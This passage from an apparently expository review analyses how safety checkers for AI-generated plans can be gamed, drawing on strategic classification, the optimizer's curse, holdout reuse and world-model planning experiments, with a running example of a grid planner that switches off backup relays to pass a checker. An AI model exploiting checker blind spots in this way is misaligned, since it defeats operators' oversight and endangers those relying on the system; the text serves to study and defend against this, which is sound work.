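The algorithm uses a smoother loss that is never smaller than the error. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld also add a penalty for rules that are easy to manipulate, which keeps the search from getting stuck at a poor solution. After T repetitions, the worst-case loss exceeds the best possible by at most a term proportional to 1/√T plus a sampling term that shrinks as 1/√n for n training examples. Quadrupling the repetitions therefore halves the first term. The repetitions all run on a computer before anyone sees the rule, which suits a checker that must avoid a bad first round.

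The method gives little help if the set includes costs close to zero. In the simplest version, the largest increase in the total that a person can afford is

u√(w₁²/k₁ + w₂²/k₂ + …),

where u is the gain from acceptance, wᵢ is the weight that the rule gives to feature i, and kᵢ is that feature's entry in the cost matrix. The guarantee requires every kᵢ to be positive and this increase to stay bounded. As kᵢ approaches zero, the increase grows without limit unless wᵢ shrinks too, so the minimax rule must all but ignore any feature that might be nearly free to change. It can still use the others. But if every feature might be nearly free, all the weights shrink towards zero, and the rule ends up treating everyone the same.

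This is a sensible answer to the designer's question, but it isn't a useful checker. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld advise making the set of possible costs no larger than necessary. They conjecture, but don't prove, that the guarantee weakens gradually if the true cost lies outside the set.

A rule can also change the costs of manipulation. When American colleges made admissions tests optional during the pandemic, demand and prices for test preparation fell, and families spent more on things like essay coaching. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh, 2026) models a designer who knows that today's rule will affect tomorrow's costs, but not exactly how. In the paper's experiments, taking this into account reduced the designer's losses, partly because she could choose rules that changed costs in ways that made gaming harder.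 The model still requires costs to stay above zero. An AI checker might also lower costs, since a widely used checker gives people a reason to build tools for getting plans past it.

### Tests that allow for falsification

The methods above give each set of features a definite yes or no. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, consider a single agent and also let the designer approve at random. In their main example, a regulator tests a manufacturer's cars for emissions and wants to approve only the compliant ones. The manufacturer wants every car approved and can secretly falsify the result, at a cost that rises with the size of the falsification.

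The best test depends on how high the costs are:

- If they are high, the regulator raises the standard until no noncompliant car is worth falsifying up to it. Compliant cars that fall short of the new standard are still worth falsifying, so she makes no mistakes. This is the same solution as the pass mark of 70.
- If they are intermediate, she sets the standard at the top of the scale and approves some noncompliant cars with a small probability. This gives the manufacturer something to lose by falsifying their results.
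- If they are low, she must also reject some compliant cars at random. Otherwise, it would be worth falsifying the results of even very dirty cars.

In an intermediate case of the pass-mark example, raising a score costs 0.03 per point. Jury always passes a presented score of 100. She passes a presented score s between 33⅓ and 50 with probability 1 − 0.015(100 − s), and she fails every other score. A candidate who stays at 40 has a 10% chance of passing, which is worth 0.2. Moving to 100 would cost 1.8 and gain 2, which also leaves 0.2, so the candidate has no reason to move. Qualified candidates do move to 100, and they all pass. The error falls from 17% to about 2%.

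Jury achieves this by deliberately passing some unqualified candidates, which is unacceptable if a single false acceptance can be catastrophic. But Perez-Richet and Skreta's family of tests also includes some that avoid false acceptances. Since only the ratio of gain to cost matters, Jury can reduce the gain when she can't raise the cost. At 0.03 per point, climbing from 50 to 100 costs 1.5. If Jury passes only 75% of candidates who score 100, reaching that score is worth 1.5, so no unqualified candidate benefits from climbing. Qualified candidates still benefit, and three quarters of them pass.

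| Cost per point | Error with the best fixed mark | Error with the best random test | Qualified candidates who pass if no unqualified candidate may pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.04 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.03 | 17% | 2% | 75% |
| 0.02 | 50% | 13% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 31% | 25% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Random tests therefore make the decline more gradual, but they don't prevent it. In the last column, the pass rate falls in proportion to the cost, so at 0.001 per point only one qualified candidate in forty would pass. Jury must also know a lower bound on the cost, and candidates must not be able to retry after an unlucky draw. Perez-Richet and Skreta prove that when falsification is free and secret, no test gives the regulator any useful information, so she approves every car or none, depending on whether the average car is worth approving.

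If the regulator can detect falsification, she can do better by trusting the results less, which hurts the manufacturer even when the manipulation cost is zero. Suppose 30% of cars are compliant, and the regulator gains 1 from approving a compliant car and loses 1 from approving a noncompliant one. On the test, a compliant car gets "high" two thirds of the time and "middle" one third of the time. A noncompliant car gets "middle" one seventh of the time and "low" otherwise.

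If the manufacturer is honest, 10% of all cars are compliant and get a middle result, and another 10% are noncompliant and get the same result. The regulator is then just willing to approve middle results. If the manufacturer makes any noncompliant cars look compliant, noncompliant cars outnumber compliant ones among the middle results, and she rejects all of them. The manufacturer gets 40% of its cars approved by being honest and can't do better by falsifying. The regulator's payoff is 0.2, compared with 0.3 if she could see which cars were compliant. Perez-Richet and Skreta prove that when there are only two kinds of car, the best such test secures at least half of the full-information payoff, even if falsification is free.

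A quarter of the approved cars in this example are noncompliant, so the test would be inadequate for catastrophic risks. A plan checker could in principle do better. Perez-Richet and Skreta point out that a regulator who could commit to rejecting whenever she detected falsification would make no mistakes, and a checker is a fixed procedure, so it can be built to follow this rule. But they assume that detection is perfect. For a plan, falsification means that the real consequences are worse than the predicted ones, and if a checker could always detect this, manipulation would not have been a problem in the first place.

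### What a planner pays to alter a plan

Manipulation costs may be higher than they seem, because a change that is easy to make can still be expensive. Hardt and colleagues note that spammers could easily change most of the features in the Apontador data, so their cost function is based on the revenue spammers would lose. It makes removing links or phone numbers ten times as expensive as adding words or capital letters, relative to how much each feature normally varies.

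Hardt and colleagues' method succeeded in detecting spam with a cost function that was only roughly right, which suggests that moderate errors in the function need not be disastrous. They used 7,076 reviews, half of them spam, and 15 features. They designed the rule for one cost function and then let simulated spammers respond according to another. The second function included a squared-distance term that the method ignored, and in one set of tests its feature weights were at an angle of about 23 degrees to those of the first.

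This experiment is evidence against giving too much weight to Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's worst case. However, only the reviews were real. The spammers' responses came from the model, and Hardt and colleagues call their cost values "rather arbitrary". The experiment shows that the method tolerates errors of a certain size, but it can't show that a designer's guess about real spammers would be within that margin.

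A planner can also lose value by altering its plan. Suppose its favourite plan is worth v(x) to it, the altered plan is worth v(y), and carrying out no plan is worth zero. Acceptance of the favourite plan would be worth v(x), and the alteration costs v(x) − v(y), which leaves the planner with v(y). The alteration is therefore worthwhile whenever v(y) is above zero, so lost value deters the planner only from submitting plans that are worth nothing to it.

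A spam message without its link is close to worthless, so the spammer has little reason to send it. The power-grid planner, by contrast, has a second plan that is still valuable to it. It would most like to run the lines at 110% of capacity, which is worth 9 to it, but switching off the backup relays instead is worth 6. Changing plans loses it 3, but the loss does not protect the grid, because the planner still gains 6 by getting the relay plan accepted.

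The reply is therefore strongest when the dangerous part of a plan is also what makes it valuable to the planner, as with the spammer's link, and weaker when the danger is a side effect that the planner could hide at little cost. Designers have to know the planner's objective to tell which case applies. Relying on that knowledge gives up one of the main attractions of guaranteed safe AI, that the guarantee does not depend on understanding the AI system.

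Planners also need computation to search for plans that the checker wrongly accepts. Designers might be able to rely on this effort if they could measure it. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) shows that such measurements are possible for people. In an experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya, an app recorded how participants used their phones. The researchers paid participants to change particular habits and used the results to estimate the cost of each change. Outgoing calls and texts were easier to manipulate than incoming ones, and average call length was easier to manipulate than the variation in call length.

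The researchers then offered participants up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if the app classified them as, for example, high earners. Telling people how the rule worked reduced the performance of standard methods by about 23%, compared with about 8% for a rule that used the measured costs.

Manipulation costs would be harder to measure for a planner. Developers could measure how much computation a system needs to get an unsafe plan past a checker. But if it succeeds, they learn only that the cost is no higher than the computation it used, and if it fails, there may still be a method that needs less computation and that it didn't find. Safety requires a lower bound on the cost, and these tests give upper bounds. The measurements can also go out of date quickly. A 2022 measurement of the cost of tailoring a proposal would have been badly wrong once Freelancer.com introduced its AI writing tool in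 April 2023.

A designer can be more confident about features that cannot be faked. Björkegren and colleagues criticise the common practice of treating the features in a rule as impossible to manipulate and all others as freely manipulable, because most human behaviour lies somewhere in between. This division may be about right for a plan checker. The planner cannot fake the switch settings in its plan if the operator carries them out exactly, and it cannot change the line capacities the operator has measured independently. It can freely change its explanations, its forecasts and any resemblance to earlier safe plans. A checker that relies only on the settings and the operator's own measurements needs no estimate of manipulation costs, but it still has to predict correctly what those settings will do.

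## From a population of agents to one planner

Strategic error is an average over people drawn at random from D, so a rule with a very small strategic error can misclassify some people every time if they are rare. Jury can tolerate this because people don't choose their starting points, but a planner chooses its plan. The rarity of wrongly accepted plans therefore protects the operator only if it makes them hard for the planner to find.

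### Counting the wrongly accepted plans

Suppose a planner can write a billion different plans, and the checker wrongly accepts one in a million of them. The checker would almost never wrongly accept a plan picked at random, but there are 1,000 plans it would wrongly accept, and the planner needs only one. Whether the planner submits one of these depends on its preferences and its ability to search, which the error rate doesn't measure.

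Even a planner that searches at random may find a plan that the checker wrongly accepts. If each draw has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting such a plan, the chance of finding at least one in 10,000 draws is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. With 50,000 draws, it is more than 99%. A planner that understands the checker can search much faster. If it knows that the world model leaves out the backup relays, it can start with plans that switch them off.

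An average is still meaningful if the planner handles many tasks. We can treat each task as an agent and let D describe how common each task is. The strategic error is then the share of tasks on which the planner gets an unsafe plan accepted. But this error is specific to one planner and one checker, so a planner that searches a thousand times as many plans may have a far higher error on the same tasks.

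The operator can cover every choice the planner might make by using the *union bound*: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. If the checker has at most a δ/K chance of wrongly accepting each of K unsafe plans, it has at most a δ chance of wrongly accepting any of them, so the bound holds whichever one the planner would have picked. These probabilities must come from randomness in how the operator built the checker, such as which test cases she happened to draw.

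For example, suppose the operator randomly samples past days, simulates each submitted plan on the demand and weather of those days, and rejects any plan that fails on even one. Call a plan unsafe if it would fail on at least 1% of all days. An unsafe plan passes n test days with probability at most 0.99ⁿ. The table gives the number of test days that keeps the total chance of a false acceptance below 1%.

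| Unsafe plans to choose from | Allowed chance of error for each | Test days needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 459 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,146 |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1,833 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 100 billion | 2,521 |

The number of days of records needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of plans, so covering a billion plans takes less than six times as many days as covering one. In practice, there can be far more than a billion plans. A plan that sets 1,000 switches on or off has 2^1000 versions, and covering them all would take about 69,000 days, or 190 years.

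The calculation also assumes that the simulation models each day correctly. If the model leaves out the relays, a plan that switches them off passes on every simulated day. The chance of falsely accepting that plan is then 1, and testing it on more days simulated with the same model does not reduce that chance to δ/K.

Running a fallible checker several times on the same plan has a similar weakness. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) studies systems that generate many candidate answers and filter them with an imperfect checker. It gives each wrong candidate its own probability of passing any one check. An average false acceptance rate of 1% could mean that every wrong candidate passes 1% of the time, and then a majority vote of three checks cuts the rate to about 0.03%. It could also mean that 1% of wrong candidates always pass, and then voting changes nothing. A planner that searches for a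 way past the checker looks for candidates that always pass.

### The strategic VC dimension

The union bound covers a planner that chooses among plans. Most of the theory of strategic classification is instead about a designer who chooses among rules, and how many examples she needs before a rule's error on them is a good guide to its error on the population. Sundaram and colleagues answer this question using the strategic VC dimension.

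In their model, each agent has features x, a true label y and a value r that it places on acceptance. The value can be negative. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for instance, some people without paid leave preferred not to qualify for a test. The loss of a rule h is

Pr[h(Δ(x, r; h)) ≠ y],

where Δ is the agent's best response and the probability is over agents (x, y, r) drawn from D. A class of rules *shatters* a group of n agents if, for each of the 2ⁿ ways of dividing them into accepted and rejected, some rule in the class produces that division after the agents respond. The strategic VC dimension d is the size of the largest group that the class can shatter. As in Hardt and colleagues' method, the learner picks the rule with the fewest errors on her examples after the agents respond. With probability 1 − δ, this comes within ε of the best rule in the class, given about

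C(d + log(1/δ))/ε²

examples, where C is a fixed constant.

When costs are separable and no agent is indifferent to the decision, d is at most 2 for any class of rules. If all agents also value acceptance equally, d is at most 1, because the groups that different rules accept are then nested, so no class can shatter a pair.

Linear rules do almost as well if a given change costs the same from every starting point. With m features and a cost that behaves like a distance, d is m + 1, the same as without strategic behaviour. But if the cost depends on the starting point, d can be infinite with only two features. To prove this, Sundaram and colleagues put n agents almost together and place 2ⁿ points on a circle around them, one for each way of dividing the agents into accepted and rejected. They choose the costs so that each agent can reach a polygon with corners at the points for the divisions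 that accept it. A straight line that cuts off a single point then accepts exactly the agents whose polygons have a corner there.

Adversarial classification, where an attacker alters an image to make a classifier mislabel it, is a special case of the model. Every agent wants the wrong decision, so r is positive for those with label −1 and negative for those with label +1. Sundaram and colleagues prove that the strategic VC dimension then equals a dimension that earlier researchers defined for adversarial attacks. Although this looks like the natural model for a hostile planner, the original image still comes from a distribution, and the guarantee is an average over images. The attacker can only alter the image it gets, whereas a planner can begin from any plan it likes.

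Closing this gap would take an impractical number of examples. If D makes a billion plans equally likely, an error rate below one in a billion means no errors. But with ε = 10⁻⁹, the sample bound is a multiple of 10¹⁸, far more than the number of plans. Even if the operator only wanted a 95% chance of finding a single wrongly accepted plan by random sampling, she would need about three billion draws, while examining every plan once would take one billion checks.

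Results that hold for every individual carry over to a planner more easily. When Jury knows the costs, the pass mark of 70 is right for every candidate, including a single candidate with any true score. The cautious method of Attias and colleagues makes no false acceptances however unrepresentative the examples are, so it doesn't matter who chooses the case, as long as the method's premises hold. A bound that allows a share ε of false acceptances doesn't give the same guarantee, because the planner's plan may fall in that share.

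### Smooth and sudden responses

A population also helps a designer who adjusts her rule by watching what people do. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies prediction rules that change the data they are meant to predict. The designer fits a rule, people respond, she refits the rule to the new data, and the cycle repeats. A rule is *performatively stable* if refitting leaves it unchanged. Strategic classification is one case of performative prediction, in which a distribution of people responds to each new rule.

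The theory assumes that small changes in the rule have small effects. The response is *ε-sensitive* if moving the rule's parameters by a distance t shifts the distribution of data by at most εt. The shift is measured by the earth mover's distance, the average distance that people have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Perdomo and colleagues also assume that the loss curves upward at a rate of at least γ and that its slope changes at a rate of at most β. If ε < γ/β, refitting converges to a unique stable rule, and each round multiplies the distance to that rule by at most εβ/γ. Perdomo and colleagues show that refitting can fail to converge if any one of these conditions fails. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, gives the same conditions.

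In the pass-mark example, with a cost of 0.1 per point and evenly spread scores, raising the mark from 70 to 71 has two main effects. The 1% of candidates with true scores between 50 and 51 give up, so their presented scores drop by about 20 points. Another 19% climb one more point to reach the new mark. Presented scores move by about 0.4 points on average, so the response is roughly 0.4-sensitive.

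Suppose there is only one candidate, whose true score is 50.5. If the mark is at least 50.5 but below 70.5, the candidate presents a score equal to the mark. At 70.5, raising the score to the mark would cost the full 2, so the candidate stays at 50.5. An arbitrarily small increase in the mark can therefore lower the presented score by nearly 20 points, which no value of ε allows.

In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, refitting never converges. The designer predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least ½ and 1 otherwise. If she predicts 0, the outcome is 1, so she changes the prediction to 1. The outcome is then 0, so she changes the prediction back to 0, and the cycle repeats.

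Having many agents isn't always enough to prevent this. In *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021), agents who best-respond exactly to a pass mark either raise their scores just to the mark or stay where they are. Their presented scores therefore pile up at the mark, with a gap just below it. The gap remains even if people have different costs of changing their scores, because a person's cost affects whether they move but not where they aim. If a random subset of people never respond, a stable rule no longer exists in the simple case that Jagadeesan and colleagues study, and repeated refitting alternates between two marks.

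Real populations often look smoother than this. Many American lenders used a credit score of 620 as a cut-off, but Jagadeesan and colleagues point out that a 2003 dataset shows no jump there. They attribute this kind of smoothness to imperfect responses, and model it by having each person respond to a slightly wrong version of the rule. If people's errors about the pass mark follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, moving the mark by t changes the distribution of presented scores by at most t/(2σ) in total variation distance, which is the largest change in the probability of any event. With σ = 5, a one-point change in the mark changes the distribution by at most 10%. With σ below 0.5, the bound for the same change exceeds 100% and so gives no information.

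A capable planner is more like the teachers who marked New York's high school exit exams, who knew the cut-offs and controlled the scores. Until reforms in 2012, they raised some students' scores to just above the cut-offs, and the distribution of scores did jump there. As a planner gets better at working out what the checker will accept, σ approaches zero and the smoothness disappears.

The power-grid planner shows why sudden responses are dangerous. Suppose the operator sets a limit between 70% and 80% of capacity, and the planner can run the lines up to that limit. Running them at 70% is worth 3 to the planner, and each extra point adds 0.3. The planner can also switch off the backup relays, but only if it keeps the lines below 70%, and this unsafe plan is worth 5. With a limit of 77%, the planner runs the lines at 77% and leaves the relays on, which is worth 5.1. If the operator lowers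 the limit to 76%, the safe plan is worth only 4.8, so the planner switches the relays off.

If there were many planners, and the values they placed on the relay plan were spread evenly between 3 and 6, the same change would raise the share that choose it from 30% to 40%. The operator could see the share rising as she tightened the limit, and stop. With one planner, she sees perfect behaviour at 80%, 79%, 78% and 77%, and then an unsafe plan. A thousand copies of the planner would not help if they all had the same values, because they would all switch at the same limit.

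### The optimizer's curse

Two older lines of research already deal with a single chooser and a fixed, imperfect test. One comes from decision analysis. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) proves that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is right on average, because an option is more likely to be picked if its estimate is too high. If three options are all worth zero and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85.

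The effect is weaker when the options' true values are further apart. In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), Smith and Winkler give an expected disappointment of 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart and 0.07 when they are three apart. (The original article gave 0.22 and 0.00 because of a simulation error.) The effect is stronger when there are more options. If all the true values are equal, the highest of 30 estimates is about 2 standard deviations too high, and the highest of a billion is about 6.

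The winner's curse affects even a planner that means well. If it submits the plan with the largest predicted safety margin, the real margin will tend to be smaller than predicted. An acceptance test can make this bias worse, as *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) shows for AI systems that propose changes to themselves and keep those that measure well. If a change does harm of size e, and the measurement error is normal with standard deviation e, the change will look like an improvement about 16% of the time. In those cases, the measurement overstates the change's value by 1.53e on average, so the harmful change looks like a gain of about half e.

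The operator can allow for this if she knows how the errors behave. Suppose a line is safe up to 90% of capacity, and the model's error in predicting the peak load is normal with a standard deviation of 2 points, independently for each plan. If an unsafe plan is chosen without regard to the errors, accepting only predictions below about 85% keeps the chance of accepting it to 1%. If the planner can choose from a billion unsafe plans, the limit has to fall to about 77% to keep the chance that any of them would be accepted to 1%. The lower limit leaves significantly more capacity unused, but the operator can tolerate that.

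Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which pulls each estimate towards what one would have expected before making it. If half of the variation among estimates is real and half is noise, the correction halves each estimate's distance from the average. The chosen option is then, on average, as good as its corrected estimate. Picking the option with the highest estimate can still be worthwhile despite the curse, as it is here, because half of that option's apparent advantage is real.

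Both remedies treat the errors as noise that the chooser cannot see. A planner that knows where the model is wrong can deliberately pick a plan with a large error, and the relay plan's error doesn't come from a normal distribution. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) gives some evidence of how much this matters in systems that generate N candidates and keep the one a verifier scores highest. If scores and true quality are jointly normal with correlation ρ, the system gets a fraction ρ of the gain from a perfect verifier. But in a synthetic test with 4,096 candidates, a verifier with a correlation of about 0.50 delivered only 0.32 of that gain, because selection favoured candidates whose scores were inflated by the verifier's flaws. Calculations based on random noise may therefore be too optimistic even before the planner tries to fool the checker.

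### Reusing a fixed test

The other line of research comes from statistics. Data analysts often set aside a *holdout set*, a sample that they use only to test their conclusions. The test is fair if an analyst forms her hypothesis without seeing the holdout set. But if she uses the result of one test to choose what to test next, her later hypotheses depend on chance features of that sample.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates this with pure noise. The experiment used 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. A simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign and was large enough in both sets, then combined the 500 that looked best on the training set into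 a simple vote. This classifier scored over 63% on the holdout set but did no better than chance on fresh data.

The operator's test days are a holdout set too. If the planner knows nothing about which days she drew, its plan cannot depend on them, and 459 days are enough, just as they are for a single plan. Each verdict then gives the planner one bit of information about those days. After 30 verdicts, it could have seen any of 2³⁰ (about a billion) sequences of verdicts, and each might lead it to submit a different plan. The operator now needs about 2,500 days. Dwork and colleagues prove that if a test misleads with probability at most β for each hypothesis fixed in advance, it misleads with probability at most 2ᵏβ for a hypothesis chosen after learning k bits about the test.

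This is the union bound again, applied to histories instead of plans, and it suggests a way to save data. If the operator stops the process after three rejections, 1,000 submissions can produce only about 170 million histories instead of roughly 2^1000, and about 2,300 test days would be enough. Dwork and colleagues use this idea in one of their two methods for reusing a holdout set. The other, called Thresholdout, compares the results on the training and holdout data. It returns the training result if the two are close, and otherwise returns the holdout result with random noise added. In the experiment with random labels, this kept the reported accuracy close to the true accuracy.

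The number of questions Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the number of holdout examples, n, as long as the analyst overfits at most about n² times. But Dwork and colleagues cite proofs that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can accurately answer more than about n² questions from someone who knows the true distribution and chooses each question based on earlier answers.

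These methods fit plan checking better than the sample bounds of strategic classification do, because they protect an average over the days on which a plan might run, and the planner doesn't control the weather on those days. But they rely on keeping the test days hidden. In a Stackelberg game the checker is public, so the planner can run it privately as often as it likes. The operator then needs a guarantee that covers every plan at once, such as a union bound over all K plans. Dwork and colleagues note that under such a guarantee, it doesn't matter whether the analyst chooses adaptively.

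### Rational responses

The assumption that agents find their exact best response may fit AI planners better than it fits people. In *Beyond Rational Illusion*, Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026) argue that people systematically deviate from their best response. They fear losses more than they value equal gains, judge outcomes against personal reference points and overrate small probabilities. A rule designed for rational agents can therefore fail in two directions.

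Lv and colleagues call it *over-defence* when the rule guards against manipulation that doesn't happen. If nobody inflates their score, a pass mark of 70 fails all the qualified candidates between 50 and 70. They make up 20% of all candidates, so the error rate is the same as Jury's with a pass mark of 50 when everyone inflated their score. In *under-defence*, people change their features more than a rational agent would, and some get past a rule that allowed only for rational changes. In experiments on synthetic and real data, a method that models these biases performed well across different patterns of behaviour.

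A designer who expects an AI planner has less reason to model human biases. Jagadeesan and colleagues criticise the rational model because, among a broad class of models, it leads to the strictest pass mark and puts the heaviest burden on qualified people. That is a good reason not to use it for loan applicants, but a strict mark is a sensible precaution against a planner that may find nearly every way to game the test. How often planners find these ways would need to be measured.

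But the operator is sometimes safe only because the planner responds exactly. With a limit of 80%, the grid planner's best safe plan is worth 6 and the relay plan is worth 5, so an exact planner leaves the relays on. A planner that accepts any plan within 1 of its best option might switch them off, and the checker would not prevent it.

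## Whether planners find the errors of the models they plan against

A planner that gives its exact best response finds the most useful plan the checker will accept, however few such plans there are. A real planner has to search, and it may stop before it finds a plan that the checker wrongly accepts. Experiments in simulated robotics show how far search gets when the model stays fixed. The planner looks for actions that a learned world model predicts will reach a goal, and the researchers then run those actions in a simulator. A plan that reaches the goal in the model's prediction but not in the simulator corresponds to a false acceptance.

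### Longer searches and worse plans

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, studied *latent* world models released by other groups, which predict a compact numerical description of what a camera would see. The planner receives a picture of the goal and searches for a plan that minimizes the distance between the description of that picture and the description predicted for the end of the plan. In the Wall task, an agent moves between two rooms joined by a door.

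The planner uses the cross-entropy method (CEM):

1. It samples 300 sequences of 25 actions from a probability distribution.
2. It predicts the cost of each sequence with the world model and keeps the 30 cheapest.
3. It refits the distribution to those 30 and starts again, for 30 iterations in all.

The plan is the mean of the final distribution. Tian and colleagues also ran the plan from every earlier iteration in the simulator, using the same starting point.

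On 148 Wall problems, success peaked at 56% after 11 iterations, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. Success fell less on two other tasks, from 68% to 64% on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, and from 80% to 77% on TwoRoom, another navigation task.

Success rates understate the losses, because a search can solve new problems while it starts failing ones it had solved earlier. Tian and colleagues therefore take all the problems that a search solved at some iteration and call the share that its final plan fails the *adversarial rate*. On Wall, CEM solved 122 problems at some iteration but failed 64 of them with its final plan, a rate of 52%. Wherever Tian and colleagues could compare the final plan with the earlier one that worked, the final plan had the lower predicted cost.

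They ran the same test on thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. Some used a second planner, MPPI, which averages sampled plans and gives more weight to those with lower predicted costs. In seven combinations, the final plans failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that earlier plans had solved. These seven include both planners and all three world models.

The predictions were almost useless for detecting which plans would fail. Tian and colleagues measured how often a score ranks a failed plan as more suspicious than a successful one, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. The predicted cost did so 51% of the time on Wall and 55% on Cube, and the best score computed from the predictions reached 63%. Scores based on the planned actions also reached at most 63%. Measures of how unusual a prediction looks fail because the search has already pushed every plan towards a prediction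 that looks like success. Nearly all the failed plans had predicted endings as close to the training data as real camera frames are.

### How selection finds errors without looking for them

The cross-entropy method (CEM) has no information about where the model is wrong. But it keeps the plans the model rates best, so the optimizer's curse applies again in every round.

Suppose that 3 of the first 300 candidates contain an error that makes them look better than every candidate without it. The planner keeps all 3 among its top 30, so their share rises from 1% to 10%. If the next 300 candidates inherit that share, 30 of them contain the error, and the planner keeps exactly those 30. After two rounds of selection, every remaining candidate contains the error. In real searches, candidates inherit features less reliably, but there are also many more rounds.

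Tian and colleagues measured the change on Wall by running 50 candidates from a single iteration. At iteration 10, on average 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs. By iteration 20 only 44% did, so the planner was selecting mostly on the model's errors.

They also traced the mistake to the training data. In the pictures used to train the Wall model, one unit of action moves the agent by two units, but the recorded positions change by only one. The model learned both rates, so it predicted only half the actual change in position. Its error on held-out data looked normal because those data contain the same mismatch. The failing plans used actions that were too large. This is much like the power-grid checker that leaves out the backup relays, except that nobody intended the exploit.

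A planner that follows gradients has the same problem. A plan's predicted cost is its true cost minus the model's underestimate of that cost. A small step that lowers the predicted cost can therefore either lower the true cost or increase the underestimate, and the planner can't distinguish between the two. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, measured both quantities for a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. Over the first 10 gradient steps, the true cost fell from 25.3 to 23.0. After 90 steps it was 23.4, and the underestimate had nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7.

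The same model ranked recorded action sequences more accurately than plans found by search. At each of 300 states, Liu and colleagues had it choose the best of eight plans, which guessing would get right 12.5% of the time. It chose correctly 27% of the time when the plans were recorded action sequences, but only 12% of the time when they came from long gradient searches. The searched plans may have been harder to rank because they were closer to one another in quality, but that wouldn't explain why the average optimism was 17.4 for searched plans and 1.9 for recorded ones.

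To learn a plan checker's error rate, an operator has to measure it on plans produced by a search against that checker, and measure it again when the search improves.

### Where search did little harm

The other six of Tian and colleagues' combinations lost at most 8% of the problems they had solved. Two lost none, including one that had solved all 50 of its problems. So a fixed, imperfect model doesn't always mislead a planner, at least with this much search.

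One reason planners can miss a model's errors is that many are still far from a best response. In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated search failures from scoring failures by computing the planner's own predicted cost for a known solution. If the known solution has a lower predicted cost than every plan the planner tried, the search missed a plan that the model scores as better. Otherwise, the model scored at least one of the tried plans as at least as good as a real solution.

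On PushT, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place, CEM failed 34 of 96 problems with one model, and 29 of these were search failures. On Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks, all 67 failures with the same type of model were scoring failures. The scoring rule itself was sound there, since it ranked a successful plan above a failed one 94% of the time when applied to the real outcomes. That fell to 54% when it was applied to the predicted outcomes.

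More search therefore affected the two tasks differently. With four times as many candidates, the planner solved 70 of the PushT problems instead of 62, but 43 of 112 Metaworld problems instead of 45. With another model, Metaworld successes rose from 27 to 34, which could be chance. Jia and colleagues then made the PushT model cruder by storing its parameters with fewer bits. On 32 problems, the share of failures due to scoring rose from 22% at full precision to 80% at 6 bits and 100% at 3 bits. The task and the planner were unchanged, so the quality of the model determined what kind of failure the search produced.

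Jia and colleagues classify most Wall failures as search failures too, which seems to conflict with the results of Tian and colleagues. Both can be right, because a failing plan may have a lower predicted cost than a good plan the planner found earlier, but a higher predicted cost than another good plan the planner didn't find.

*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) reports a clearer null result. It tests a planner that replaces the world model with a linear approximation around the current plan, solves the simpler problem exactly, moves to the solution and repeats. Younger compared the predicted return of each executed plan with the return the simulated robot received. The predictions were too high for every planner, by 2.05 to 2.19 when planning 10 steps ahead and by 2.41 to 2.56 when planning 30. The new planner, started from a sampled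 plan, overestimated returns by about as much as CEM and MPPI, which rely on random sampling, although a more precise optimiser might be expected to exploit the model more.

This shows that one kind of search exploited the model no more than two others did. All three may still have exploited it, since they all choose plans by predicted return. On the easier of the two tasks, the robot's average return per episode was between about 1.3 and 2.3, so an error of 2 is large. Younger attributes this error to how the model learned to value future states, which would affect all the planners equally. The robot also had only two controls, and each setting had only one trained model.

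Younger's planners also had to satisfy a learned safety check, a network that estimates the distance to the nearest hazard. This is closer to plan checking, because the planners looked for the most rewarding plans that would pass. The check held up well. After a plan that passed, the robot hit a hazard within the planning horizon about once in 2,000 steps, compared with once in 30 after a plan that failed. Over 720 episodes, the new planner had 12 accidents with no failed check beforehand. CEM and MPPI had 5 and 6 such accidents with 512 samples per round, and 7 and 13 with 128 times as many. The increase is what we would expect if more search found more of the check's errors, but with numbers this small it could easily be chance.

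### Repairing the check and the model

One can test whether a plan's actions fit its predicted outcome. Tian and colleagues trained a small network on real transitions to infer the actions taken between two consecutive states. Their *round-trip check* applies this network to the states that the world model predicts for a plan and compares the inferred actions with the planned ones. The world models predict one state for every five actions, and many sets of five lead to the same state, so the check compares only the sum of each set.

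The average squared mismatch r becomes a penalty, and the planner minimises ĉ + λr instead of the predicted cost ĉ alone, where λ sets the weight of the penalty. It then prefers a good plan to a bad one that the model overrates if

λ(r_bad − r_good) > ĉ_good − ĉ_bad.

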